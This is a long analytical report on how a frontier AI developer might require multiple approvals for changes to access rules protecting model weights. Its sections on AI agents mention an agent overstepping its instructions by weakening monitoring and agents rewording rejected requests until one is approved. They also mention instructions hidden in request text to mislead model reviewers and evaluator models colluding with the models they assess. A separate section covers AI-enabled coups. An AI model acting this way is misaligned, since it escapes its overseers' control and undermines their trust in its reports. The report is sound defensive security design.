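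Besides finding no evidence that outside approval went with fewer failed changes, DORA tested an explanation for how approval might do harm, in which more approvals lead teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which then fail more often. The data supported this. (One sentence in the report describes earlier research as finding heavy approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures. This is probably a slip, since the next paragraph reports no such benefit. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, also found no correlation.)

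DORA's current guidance on change approval still cites the 2019 result, and DORA doesn't appear to have published a newer measurement of outside approval.

A survey like this can't establish that approval caused the slow releases. DORA observes that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so the failures may have come first. Organizations with more than 5,000 employees also did worse than smaller ones. DORA partly attributes this to their heavy processes, but large organizations may release slowly for other reasons and also happen to have approval boards.

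Even if approval slows down releases, the finding may not apply to access rules. DORA's failure rate doesn't count an overly permissive rule if it breaks nothing. Its measures also count any delay as bad performance, although waiting a day for a permanent exemption may do no harm. Release boards often review a large bundle of new code, while an edit to an access policy may be one line.

The batching problem could well apply to changes in access rules too, though. If every edit takes a week to approve, an administrator has a reason to ask once for broad access instead of five times for narrow access. The evaluators' exemption might start out with 40 people on it because nobody wanted to file another request when the next member joined.

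DORA's objection is also narrower than critics of approval sometimes suggest, because the peer review it recommends is a form of approval by a second person. DORA agrees that no individual should control a change from start to finish. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group, so part of the problem may be confusion about whom to ask.

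Critics also point out that boards rarely reject changes. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) describes a study by Britain's financial regulator of about a million software changes, in which boards approved more than 90 percent of major changes and some firms rejected none in 2019. A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping unless we know how many of the changes were bad. In the running example, 1 percent of changes are bad, so a perfect board would approve 99 percent.

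### How employees get around slow approval

If approval takes too long, people may find another way to get what they need. *How Users Bypass Access Control* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012) is the most detailed study of this and draws on interviews with 118 people at a multinational company. *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational* (Bartsch, 2012) gives a fuller account. The interviews took place between January and September 2010 and lasted about 45 minutes each. They covered security rules in general, and Bartsch picked out the passages about permissions.

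Of the 118 people, 75 described problems with permissions. Many of them wanted a lasting permission to read a folder or use a system, which is an access-rule change under this report's definitions. They complained about the effort of making a request, the wait for an answer and not knowing whom to ask. One employee said of such requests that "it can take so long, months, to get something through".

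Bartsch counted 58 mentions of people getting around the controls. The most common method was sharing a password (21 mentions), followed by sending a document by email or on a disc (12). Some teams kept spare accounts ready for new temporary staff. Most employees said they generally followed the rules and felt uneasy about breaking them.

One comparison in the study is close to the choice between heavy and light approval. The company had two systems for sharing documents:

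- For shared folders, an employee filled in a form, and both a line manager and the person responsible for the folder had to approve it.
- For SharePoint sites, an employee clicked a link, and one local person decided.

Interviewees mentioned trouble with the procedure, including its effects, 59 times for shared folders and 29 times for SharePoint. They mentioned trouble with the quality of decisions 23 times for SharePoint and nine times for shared folders. The local decision-makers often had no training and no guidance on who should get access. Light approval wasn't always faster. One employee said that a SharePoint request could go unanswered for months with nobody to follow up with, whereas a shared-folder request at least had a reference number.

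These figures count mentions, so they are weak evidence of how common workarounds were. Employees volunteered in response to a newsletter that offered a gift voucher, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to come forward. The data also come from one company and depend on what people chose to admit. The study is still good evidence that some honest employees share passwords when permissions take too long.

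Workarounds could undo the approval scheme at the weights store. A researcher with a four-hour grant might copy the weights to the evaluation team's own storage so that nobody there has to file a request again. Anyone allowed to read that storage could then read the weights, however strict the rules on the weights store. An approver tired of being woken up might also lend a colleague the login, which would reduce two approvals to one.

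Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, offer an explanation for this behavior. Each employee has a limited willingness to put up with security tasks, and weighs the effort of each task against its benefits. Once the effort passes a threshold, compliance falls. They therefore argue that managers should budget this willingness and use it where compliance matters most. A later interview study, *Comply or die is dead*, analyzed the reasons 126 employees gave for breaking security policies and identified a conflict between security and getting work done.

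The budget is a useful idea, although nobody can look up its size. It implies that all approvals draw on the same limited patience. If the developer demands three approvals for edits to the payroll group, its administrators may have less patience for approvals on edits to the weights store's policy, and may resent the whole scheme.

### When the emergency route becomes the normal one

When normal access rules are too strict for the work, staff can come to rely on the emergency route. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a hospital's patient record system, in which staff could open a record outside their normal permissions by giving a reason. They concluded that staff used this route too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for it to count as an exception.

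A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a study of Norwegian access controls in which staff had authorized themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records. About 45 percent of users had done so.

Frequent use also made it harder to catch misuse. Røstad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to audit the log, because it was huge and many users had picked a ready-made reason or typed something uninformative. This is a serious problem for allowing access first and checking afterwards. A reviewer can call everyone who used an emergency route if only ten people use it a year, but when thousands use it every week, a nurse who looks up a neighbor's records is hard to tell from everyone else.

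The informative reasons helped Røstad and Edsberg work out which permissions the staff should have had all along. A developer could do the same with its break-glass log. If the evaluators keep invoking an emergency to read the weights on Friday afternoons, the normal rule probably doesn't fit their work, and more warnings won't change that.

Hospitals are only partly comparable to a cloud company. Hospital staff could open the emergency route themselves in seconds, and care is hard to predict. An engineer who has to take a security key out of a safe will use the emergency route less often.

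### Two-person control at the NSA

An organization may also adopt a two-person rule but never fully implement it. In 2013, after a contractor took about 1.5 million sensitive documents, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began 40 projects to protect itself against insiders. One would require two people for access to its data centers and machine rooms. By June 2015, the agency had told two congressional committees that 34 of the 40 were complete.

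Defense Department auditors then examined seven of the projects and visited four sites. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), the NSA had implemented two of the projects, had partly implemented two more, including the two-person rule, and had not effectively implemented the other three. At three of the four sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks inside the protected rooms. The agency also had no guidance on who should hold the keys.

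The findings on administrators' powers are more relevant to access rules. The NSA revoked some users' privileged access and required a written justification to restore it. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had cut the number of its system administrators. But auditors found that the total number of privileged users rose steadily once people began to reapply, and they recommended that approvers follow consistent procedures. The agency couldn't document how many privileged users it had started with because it no longer had the manually kept spreadsheet that listed them.

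The NSA replied that it had acted under great urgency and that its progress was a good news story. The DoD Office of Inspector General accepted the point about urgency but blamed the lack of a plan and of any way to measure completion. It didn't find that employees had avoided the two-person rule because it was inconvenient. The audit is therefore evidence about how hard such rules are to carry out, even for an agency with a strong motive, a large budget and orders from its director. It also concerns doors and server racks, whereas a cloud provider's software can enforce a second approval on every edit without physical locks.

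### What a bad change costs

A bad change that nobody stops also wastes time. In the earlier example, an extra half-hour of delay on each of 1,000 changes added up to 500 hours a year. One mistake that keeps 100 people from working for seven and a half hours wastes 750 hours. An extra approval would therefore save as much time as it takes if it prevented two such mistakes every three years. Fewer would be enough if the people waiting for approval could get on with other work.

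A faulty policy change set off Google's outage in June 2025, which lasted about that long and affected far more than 100 people. Google's own account, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, only partly supports using the outage as an example of what review can prevent. Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes, found the cause within ten, and had switched off the faulty check within 40. Despite this fast response, recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in one of the larger regions because the restarting software overloaded a database.

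Google doesn't say whether anyone reviewed the policy change beforehand. It initially blamed an invalid automated update, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, so there may have been no human request for a colleague to approve. An approver might also have missed the danger, because it depended on a bug in other code. Google's planned fixes include copying such data gradually, testing more thoroughly and making new code easy to switch off, but not adding approvers.

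After the recovery, Google froze all manual policy changes until it had completely repaired the system. A freeze delays good changes more than any approval scheme would, so engineers who needed to make such changes had to wait because of someone else's mistake. The outage is good evidence that a bad policy change can waste a great deal of time, but it doesn't show that a second or third approver would have saved any.

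### Making approval less of a burden

Since March 5, 2026, AWS administrators have been able to send an approval team a test request to see who responds (*Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). AWS says teams can stop responding because people leave, the wrong approvers were chosen or engagement declines, and it recommends a test every 90 days. Snowflake advises customers to review their list of approvers every quarter.

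A test vote can reveal that two of the five approvers have left while the other three can still approve replacements. It doesn't reveal whether approvers read what they approve. A company could test this by occasionally filing a request they should reject, with a safeguard that stops it from taking effect.

A larger pool of approvers reduces the wait. As before, the table is for approvers who are each reachable 70 percent of the time and wrongly approve 10 percent of bad requests.

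| Approvals needed | Good requests answered in time | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 96.9% | 4.2% |
| Three of five | 83.7% | 0.3% |
| Three of seven | 97.1% | 1.0% |

Requiring three of seven approvers does better than two of five on both counts, so a company that can find two more suitable approvers can add a third opinion without losing speed. But it then has two more accounts to protect and two more people to train. The advantage also shrinks if all seven think alike or take holidays at the same time.

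Expiry dates can help with urgent but temporary requests, which led to some of the password sharing that Bartsch described. The developer could require two approvals for an exemption that ends after a week and three for a permanent one. An administrator in a hurry would then have a quick, legitimate option, and a mistaken exemption would end within a week. But if the company has 20 exemptions and each lapses every 90 days, its approvers face about 80 renewals a year, most of them routine, and may stop reading them.

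Somebody outside the approval team has to be able to step in when there is a deadlock. Snowflake's support staff can do this when a customer files a ticket, and they also handle security incidents that can't wait for normal review. Filing a ticket is much less likely to become a habit than pressing a button on a hospital screen, because the customer has to explain itself to another company. But it may be slow, so a company that might need a repair within minutes should find out in advance how quickly Snowflake answers these tickets.

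### How many approvals people will tolerate

Nobody seems to have measured how many approvals a week people will handle before they stop reading them or look for a way around them. The interviews suggest that the wait and the effort matter more than the number of signatures. Employees shared passwords because getting a permission took months or they couldn't find out whom to ask. Approval within an hour gives them much less reason to share passwords.

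If all 1,000 rule changes need two approvals from a team of five, each approver casts an average of 400 votes a year, or about eight a week. With three approvals, it is about 12 a week, on top of any requests for ordinary access. This workload is probably tolerable as part of a job, though the studies can't confirm it, and approvers may vote less carefully as the task becomes routine.

If only the 12 changes a year to the weights store need three approvals, each approver casts about seven votes a year. Few people would go to much trouble to avoid that. With so few votes, the greater risk is that approvers forget how the system works or miss the email. Four test votes a year would help.

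A company can find its own limit by watching for signs that it has gone too far. Bartsch recommends monitoring workarounds as symptoms of a bad rule or a slow procedure. Requests that lapse unanswered and repeated use of the emergency route are the easiest signs to count, because both leave records. Shared passwords and private copies of the weights are harder to find, and the staff who know about them will probably mention them only if the company asks how to fix the procedure before it asks who broke the rule.

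## Which changes a frontier AI developer should protect most

If approvers have limited patience, a developer has to decide which few changes deserve most of it. AI companies' publications help somewhat, but they cover requests to use model weights much better than changes to the rules for using them.

### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This closely resembles the four-hour grant at the hypothetical developer's weights store.

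Anthropic separately requires additional reviews for some code changes in repositories (shared stores of files) that hold model weights and security infrastructure, and it gives designated teams ownership of the most critical parts. Programmers also have to sign their changes cryptographically, which makes it harder to submit one under a colleague's name. If the settings of the two-person system are in one of these repositories, changing them may well take more people than using the system. But Anthropic doesn't say where the settings are, which changes get additional reviews or how many reviewers they need.

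Anthropic meant these measures to stop criminals, corporate spies and "basic insiders", whom it defines as employees with no access to the systems that process the weights. It did not mean them to stop "sophisticated insiders", who have such access or can request it. An administrator who can't read the weights but can edit the rule on who can read them seems to count as a basic insider, even though one edit could give that administrator access. Defining insiders by what they could obtain by any route would avoid this problem.

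In a post about the same measures, Anthropic said it would keep improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on October 19, 2026, sets a target of July 1, 2027 for broadly strengthening the security of its internal systems. The public version doesn't mention who approves changes to access rules, but Anthropic removed some details to avoid helping attackers, so we can't infer from the omission what the company does internally.

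A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, quotes a promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to add security controls during development for models at or near its "Critical" capability threshold. The commentary calls the details vague or missing and makes a similar complaint about frontier developers in general. Google has a more specific rule, which requires a second engineer to review edits to the policy on what software a service may run. However, Google described this rule for its infrastructure as a whole rather than for AI models.

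### What RAND and the SL5 draft ask for

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts and sets out five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. At SL2, it groups direct access to the weights with access to "any code or configuration files that affect the security of the system". That wording seems to cover access rules, so an edit to the policy on the weights store would get the same protection as reading the weights. The editor would need a hardware security key and would have to log in again after a short gap, such as 60 seconds, and the system would record the edit in a log that nobody can alter.

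At SL3, the first level it designed to stop insiders, RAND adds multiparty authorization as an example of how to protect these sensitive interactions. This supports requiring as many people for a rule change as for reading the weights, which also follows from the effective-bar formula. RAND's overview of the level doesn't give a number of people for either, so it only weakly supports a stricter requirement for rule changes.

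*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) specifies part of the top security level, which is meant to resist the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft, version 0.1, adopts NIST's two-person control for privileged commands. Each organization chooses which commands the control covers, with emphasis on operations that involve protected models or the keys that encrypt them. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian, someone from the highest of five vetting tiers. The draft therefore requires stricter vetting for one approver but does not add a third.

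This version has no control specifically for changes to access rules. The omission may mean little, because this version covers only requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and a company can reconfigure an approval tool in an afternoon. Frontier developers' current best practices also fall short of the top level, according to SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

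Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting knowledge of a key between people, a form of enforcement that a policy edit can't easily undo. Suppose the developer encrypts a stored copy of the weights with a key *K*. In the simplest version, software generates a random string *R* of the same length, gives *R* to one custodian, and gives the other custodian *K* combined with *R* bit by bit. Each share alone looks random, but combining the two gives *K*. If an administrator then adds the 40 evaluators to the store's access policy, the evaluators can download the files but can't decrypt them.

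Splitting the key works less well for a model in use, because the computers running it need the decrypted weights. Someone who can change the software that combines the shares could also steal the key the next time two custodians combine theirs. A developer that splits its keys should therefore protect that software as strictly as its approver lists.

At SL5, RAND would also have no system for recovering a lost key. This removes an emergency route that a lone insider might use, but if the custodians lose their shares of the key, the company permanently loses that copy of the model. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million to train, so few developers would accept that risk for their only copy.

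### Four classes of change

The table below shows one way the hypothetical developer could rank rule changes by how much approval each needs. RAND and the SL5 draft don't rank them this way. The numbers of approvals, time limits and volumes in the table are illustrative and untested.

| Class | Example | Approvals besides the requester | Time limit | Requests | Approvals per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
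| Timed grants | A researcher reads the weights | 1 | Access ends after 4 hours | 50 a week | 50 |
| Everyday changes | A new hire joins the payroll group | 1 | The manager rechecks the whole list every 6 months | 18 a week | 18 |
| Sensitive rules | Four evaluators get an exemption from filing requests | 2 | Anything that widens access ends after 30 days | 1 a week | 2 |
| The approval system | Someone joins the approver list | 3 | A one-day wait, then one hour to make the edit | 1 a month | 0.7 |

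Everyday changes include most updates to team membership and to the access rules for things like payroll files and results folders. The case for light approval is strongest for these changes.

The sensitive access rules are those for the model weights, training runs, unrestricted models and usage logs. The weights are included because nobody can take back a stolen copy. RAND points out that a thief can use a less secure copy however well the company guards the main one, so the protection must also cover the rules on every copy.

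The most protected changes should also include changes to any limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic enforces its limits in the network, not in hardware. Someone can presumably raise them by editing a setting. Thiergart and colleagues would build the limit into hardware, where an edit to an access rule couldn't lift it.

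A person who can alter a training run could plant a hidden flaw in the model, and removing it might require retraining the model. Anthropic's roadmap lists manipulation of training by insiders, attackers or AI models among its reasons for closer monitoring.

Unrestricted models are internal versions with weaker safeguards or none. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives several examples, including models that researchers have trained to misbehave and versions that answer dangerous questions so that evaluators can test the model's knowledge. Someone can misuse such a model without access to its weights.

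The commentary also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview, a model the company was releasing only to selected users, through a contractor's access. The commentary doesn't specify whether a bad access rule was to blame, but the case shows that a developer can lose control of who uses a model even if no one steals the weights.

Usage logs record who used which model and for what. Reading them can invade people's privacy and show a dishonest insider what reviewers can see.

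Research ideas are harder to classify. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that the techniques behind better models are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. Requiring two approvals for every research folder would therefore slow down a lot of ordinary work and protect less than the same rule does for the weights. The developer could treat access changes to most of these folders as routine and reserve the stricter rule for a few.

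### Protecting the approval system itself

The approval system includes the approver lists, the number of approvals required, the identity provider, the emergency accounts, the alerts and the log retention settings. Someone who controls these can approve their own later requests or hide what they have done.

Changes to log retention are among those to protect most, even though permission to read the logs is only a sensitive rule, because shortening the retention period can permanently destroy evidence. *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information* reproduces two relevant NIST entries. One lets only a subset of administrators manage logging, because people whom a log covers may interfere with it. The other requires two people to move or delete log records that the organization selects. RAND goes further at SL4 and calls for protecting the monitoring logs at the hardware level.

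A frontier AI developer should require stronger approval only for changes that could create an approver or top-level administrator, or let somebody take over an existing one's account. Most changes in an identity provider are harmless, and if every password reset needed three approvals, an employee who forgot a password might be unable to work for two days.

Changing a sensitive rule takes three people, including the requester, so the formula requires at least three to change the approval system as well. Requiring a fourth is a judgment call, based on the risk that someone who gets a fake approver onto the list can use that approver for every later request, so one successful deception does more damage here than elsewhere. A developer with few suitable approvers could require two approvals instead of three and rely more on the one-day wait. During the wait, every existing approver gets a notice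 and can object, which helps if a dishonest requester has picked the three most trusting colleagues.

A day is too long to wait if a bad edit to the identity provider has locked everyone out. The developer could let one approver restore the last approved settings immediately. The software should leave out anyone the company has removed since those settings were approved, so that restoring them doesn't bring back a former approver.

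### What the classes would cost

The last three classes cover the same 1,000 rule changes a year as before. If every change needed three approvals, approvers would give 3,000 approvals a year. With the classes, they would give 1,076, of which only 140 are for changes to sensitive rules and the approval system.

These rarer requests take longer to read. Suppose an approver spends two minutes on a timed grant, five on an everyday change, 20 on a change to a sensitive rule and 30 on a change to the approval system. Reading would then take a little over four hours a week across all approvers, with about one hour spent on the two strictest classes. Timed grants would take more than an hour in total, although each needs only one approval.

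The 30-day limit could create more work than the extra approvals. If ten exemptions from the sensitive rules are in force at any time, renewing each one monthly adds 240 approvals a year. After two or three renewals, the developer should either change the normal rule permanently (perhaps with a third approval) or let the exemption end.

### Loosening and tightening

The formula counts only ways of getting access, so an edit that removes access seems to need no second approver. Waiting for two approvals could also give an intruder who has taken over a researcher's account enough time to copy the weights.

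Tightening a rule can also do harm. Suppose the developer's safety team is testing an unrestricted version of the next model and finds something worrying. An executive who wants to release the model on time tells the administrator to remove the team from the access rule, "to reduce exposure". This improves security by the usual measure, because fewer people can reach the model, but it stops the people with the best reason to delay the release from finishing their tests. A research director could use the same method to shut a rival's team out of a training run.

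Some edits that appear to tighten access also weaken the approval system. If one rejection ends a request, removing the strictest approver makes it easier to get bad requests through. Cutting the number of people who can read the usage logs may leave administrators as the only people who can check their own actions. Software that compares the old and new versions of a policy would correctly report that both edits reduce access, but would miss that they weaken the approval system.

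The developer could let one person remove access immediately, but only for 72 hours. After that, access returns unless the usual number of approvers for that class has confirmed the removal. Everyone who loses access gets a notice with the reason and can raise an objection with the approvers. The security engineer can then block a stolen account over a weekend, but the executive can keep the safety team out for at most three days unless two other people agree. The software should refuse a second emergency removal of the same people for the same reason, because otherwise the executive could repeat the order every three days.

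Automatic return is also risky because busy approvers might forget to confirm a correct removal. When someone has left the company, the developer should disable their whole account in the identity provider, where no timer will turn it back on. It should also disable a stolen account there until the owner has new credentials.

A security engineer may have to act alone at night to suspend an approver whose login an intruder has stolen, but a dishonest engineer could use the same power to suspend the approver most likely to object. Until the other approvers have confirmed the suspension, the software could hold every request to loosen a sensitive rule or change the approval system. A dishonest engineer could then delay these changes but couldn't push one through.

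Many edits loosen a rule for some people and tighten it for others, for example by replacing one group with another. The simplest policy is to treat any edit that lets in anyone new as loosening the rule.

### When a new team member is a rule change

Adding someone to a team is usually an everyday change. But if a sensitive rule names the team, as the evaluators' exemption does, one approval would be enough for a change that should need two.

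The number of people with access can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts this number aggressively, for instance to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A developer can't keep to any limit if team managers can raise the number whenever they hire.

One solution is to give each group the class of the strictest rule that names it. Software would search the sensitive rules for groups, including groups nested inside other groups, and require two approvals for adding a member to any of those groups. If these groups gain 60 members a year, this adds 60 approvals, or about one a week. The software has to repeat the search whenever a rule changes, because the change may give an existing group access to the weights store.

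A cleaner solution is to keep large, general-purpose groups out of the sensitive access rules. The developer could create a small group only for reading the weights, and use the 40-person evaluation group for shared calendars and results folders. Managers could then keep adding new evaluators with one approval. Adding someone to the small group would require two, and approvers would see from its name that they were granting access to the weights.

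Both solutions can fail if software fills the groups automatically. Many companies add people to a group when the personnel system lists them in a certain department. A clerk who enters the wrong department code then in effect edits the access rule, and no approver sees a request. Software shouldn't automatically add people to groups that appear in sensitive rules, although it can safely remove people who leave.

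### AI agents as requesters

When an AI agent requests access, fewer people may be involved than when a person does. If a researcher's agent requests the weights on its own during a long task, the approver may be the only person who has thought about the request. An approver can also approve a request from their own agent, in which case access effectively requires only one person.

The approval tool should record which person started each agent and prevent that person from voting on the agent's requests. If a request would change a sensitive rule or the approval system, that person should also have to confirm the exact change before it goes to the approvers. When one agent starts another, the tool has to trace the second agent's requests back to a person, and it should reject any it can't trace.

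Confirmation matters because an agent may interpret its instructions too broadly, as OpenAI's agents did when they took routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. A researcher who tells an agent to "get the evaluation running" hasn't asked for a permanent exemption for 40 people. The researcher would probably notice that the agent had proposed one if the tool displayed the rule and required a signature.

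Agents can also file requests much faster than people can read them. An agent that keeps getting the same permission error might resubmit its request with a slightly different reason each time, which raises the chance that an approver agrees by mistake. After one rejection, the tool could refuse further requests from any agent for the same access until a person requests it.

Security standards are only beginning to deal with this. Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. A related draft, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, includes "AI as Insider Threat" as an optional additional assumption for organizations.

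### AI agents as approvers

Companies differ on using AI as an approver. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to recheck minor updates to changes people have already approved. It says this keeps the extra reviews from slowing its engineers down much. Snowflake bars service accounts from approving anything.

The two approaches suit different kinds of change. For everyday changes, a model can probably spot a wrong group name at least as well as a hurried teammate, and someone can reverse its mistakes. But if the model's approval replaces the teammate's, only one person is involved, so the developer should allow this only for changes that one person could acceptably make alone.

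Using a model to recheck minor updates after approval would be risky for access rules. Suppose two people approve an exemption for a group called "evaluators-pilot", which has four members. The administrator then deletes "-pilot" from the request, and the exemption now covers all 40 evaluators. A model comparing the two versions might treat this as a minor correction and let it through. Anthropic doesn't say that it uses Claude this way for access rules. For sensitive rules, any edit after approval should cancel the approvals, even if it looks minor.

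A model reviewer also has weaknesses that a second person doesn't. The requester writes the reason that the model reads and can hide instructions in it. Thiergart and colleagues warn about inputs designed to compromise code review by language models. If the same model writes and reviews a request, it may also make the same mistake twice. In a related setting, *Closing the AI Security Gap* raises the more worrying possibility that models a developer uses to assess the risks of other models might collude with them.

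For changes to sensitive rules or the approval system, an AI reviewer should be able to object but not give one of the required approvals. It could list who would gain access, point out that a group has 40 members, and hold a suspicious request until a person has answered its questions. If it is wrong or has been tricked, the worst result is usually a delay or a missed warning, because the change still needs the same number of human approvals. Approvers might read less carefully if they expect the AI reviewer to catch mistakes, so it may be better to show them its comments only after they have written down their own view.

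AI can also check changes after they take effect. In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to have AI search them for worrying behavior by both human and AI insiders. Such a system could detect that an exemption for four people has become one for 40, even if every approver missed it. The system would be much less useful if the agents it monitors could edit the records or change what it searches for. The developer has no good reason to let them do either, so it should block those changes outright rather than leave the decision to an approver.

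## Who should hold the approvals

After blocking the changes that nobody should make, a developer has to choose who votes on the rest. An approver can stop a bad request only if they understand it, see it in time and can refuse without serious consequences for themselves. The table compares seven possible approvers.

| Holder | Answers to | Speed | Can stop | Can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure team | Head of engineering | Minutes | An intruder with one stolen account, technical mistakes | Its own managers, colleagues trading favors |
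| Asset owners | Head of research | Hours | An administrator or AI agent with no good reason for a change | A research director, or a team in a hurry |
| Security or safety team | Usually the chief executive, through its head | Minutes, if someone is on call | Dishonest administrators and researchers | The chief executive |
| Executives | The chief executive | Hours to days | A department serving itself | Each other, or the chief executive |
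| Board committee | The board and the owners | Days to weeks | The chief executive | An owner who controls the board |
| Outside assessor | Its own managers and funders | Hours to days | The chief executive, if the vote is binding | A company that ends the contract |
| Cloud provider | Its own managers, under a contract | Depends on the contract | Anyone at the customer, for limits the provider enforces | Its own staff |

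The infrastructure team runs the cloud, so it knows best what a change to the access rules will do. Its members might notice that a rule added to a folder also gives access to the weights store. But they also file most of the change requests, so the administrator who wants to exempt the evaluators may be asking a friend for approval. Asset owners, such as the researcher responsible for the model, know whether the evaluators need the weights. But they also want the evaluation finished, so they have more to gain from agreeing than from refusing.

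A separate security team has less reason to do either group a favor, but it needs enough people to have someone on call at night. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles. The same share of a 1,000-person company would be 52 people, which is plenty for an on-call schedule.

Executives are better suited to rare decisions with commercial consequences, such as giving a partner company access to the weights. Few of them read policy code, so they depend on the requester to explain the change. A board committee has the same problem and meets less often, but it can appoint approvers and protect them from dismissal.

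The cloud provider already enforces the rules and could refuse any edit that its contract with the developer forbids. But it can't tell whether 40 evaluators need the weights, and it is another target for attackers. Anthropic lists attacks on cloud providers among the threats to its weights, and requires partners that host its models to have security equivalent to its own, including approval controls on access.

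### Five approvers with one boss

Suppose the chief executive orders an improper change that all five approvers must sign. Each has a 20 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five obey is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the five signatures offer some protection at first.

But the chief executive can move anyone who refuses to another job and appoint a replacement. If replacements are equally likely to refuse, filling all five seats with people who will approve the change takes an average of 1.25 replacements, or 0.25 per seat. The change therefore goes through after one or two reassignments on average. The people who refused may still warn others, but they can't stop the change.

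A developer should therefore count the people each route requires and also work out its command count, which is the smallest number of people who could complete the route by giving orders or replacing anyone who disobeys. If the researchers, administrators and approvers all answer to the chief executive, the command count is one on every route, however many signatures each route needs. As with the effective bar, the overall command count is the lowest count on any route.

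Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that a small group could use AI to seize power. This is a larger concern than theft by a chief executive, which some people consider too unlikely to plan for. In Forethought's summary of the work, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, they name leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try this, even in established democracies. Their argument is about what AI would make possible if it surpassed top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense, so it doesn't show how likely any particular executive is to try.

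They identify three risk factors, and access rules bear on all of them:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI workers loyal only to them. An executive now needs employees to carry out a plan, and employees can refuse.
- Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which is easier for a person who can change the rules on training runs.
- A few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Two rule changes would be enough, one to let in their allies and one to shut out everyone else.

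Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. Strict approval can conflict with the last recommendation. If the chief executive's allies hold all the approvals, they can refuse everyone else access, and requiring stronger approval for rule changes would make their monopoly harder to break.

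Anthropic's May 2025 security standard excluded from its scope insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. That would include an executive entitled to ask for a four-hour access grant, so the standard wasn't designed for this threat.

The exclusion comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) introduced the framework and has revised it several times. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, so the 2025 exclusion shouldn't be cited as current policy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists model weight security among its "blocking interventions", but in a section on misaligned models, which are a different threat. A control that stops a model from copying weights may do nothing to stop a person who can order the control removed.

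### What an outsider's vote would add

An outside approver can refuse the chief executive without losing their job. Requiring an outsider's signature also helps the approvers inside the company, because a security engineer who doesn't want to confront the chief executive can point to that requirement and say the outsider will ask why.

The argument for approvers who are independent of the chief executive gets stronger as AI does more of the work. When moving the weights takes ten engineers, any of them can object. But if AI agents can do the whole job, the approver may be the only other person whose cooperation is needed, and one who depends on the chief executive for a salary is a weak safeguard.

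Outsiders would need to know a lot about the company to vote sensibly. An outsider who sees only a request form, for example, won't know that a group has 40 members. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model from outside isn't enough, because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. The paper is about improving assessment, but its point about controls also applies to access rules.

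The software also has to require the outsider's approval every time, separately from the M-of-N count. Under an ordinary M-of-N rule, adding an outsider to the list only gives the company one more person it can ask, because it can still get the approvals it needs from its own employees.

An approver from outside the company shouldn't depend on the company's identity provider, because its administrators could take over the outsider's login. It is safer for the outsider to sign each approval with a cryptographic key on a device the company doesn't manage. The software then checks the signature, and changing that software must require the same approvals as changing the approver list.

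### How far companies have let outsiders in

Anthropic has begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what belongs in them.

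The redactions can be extensive. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

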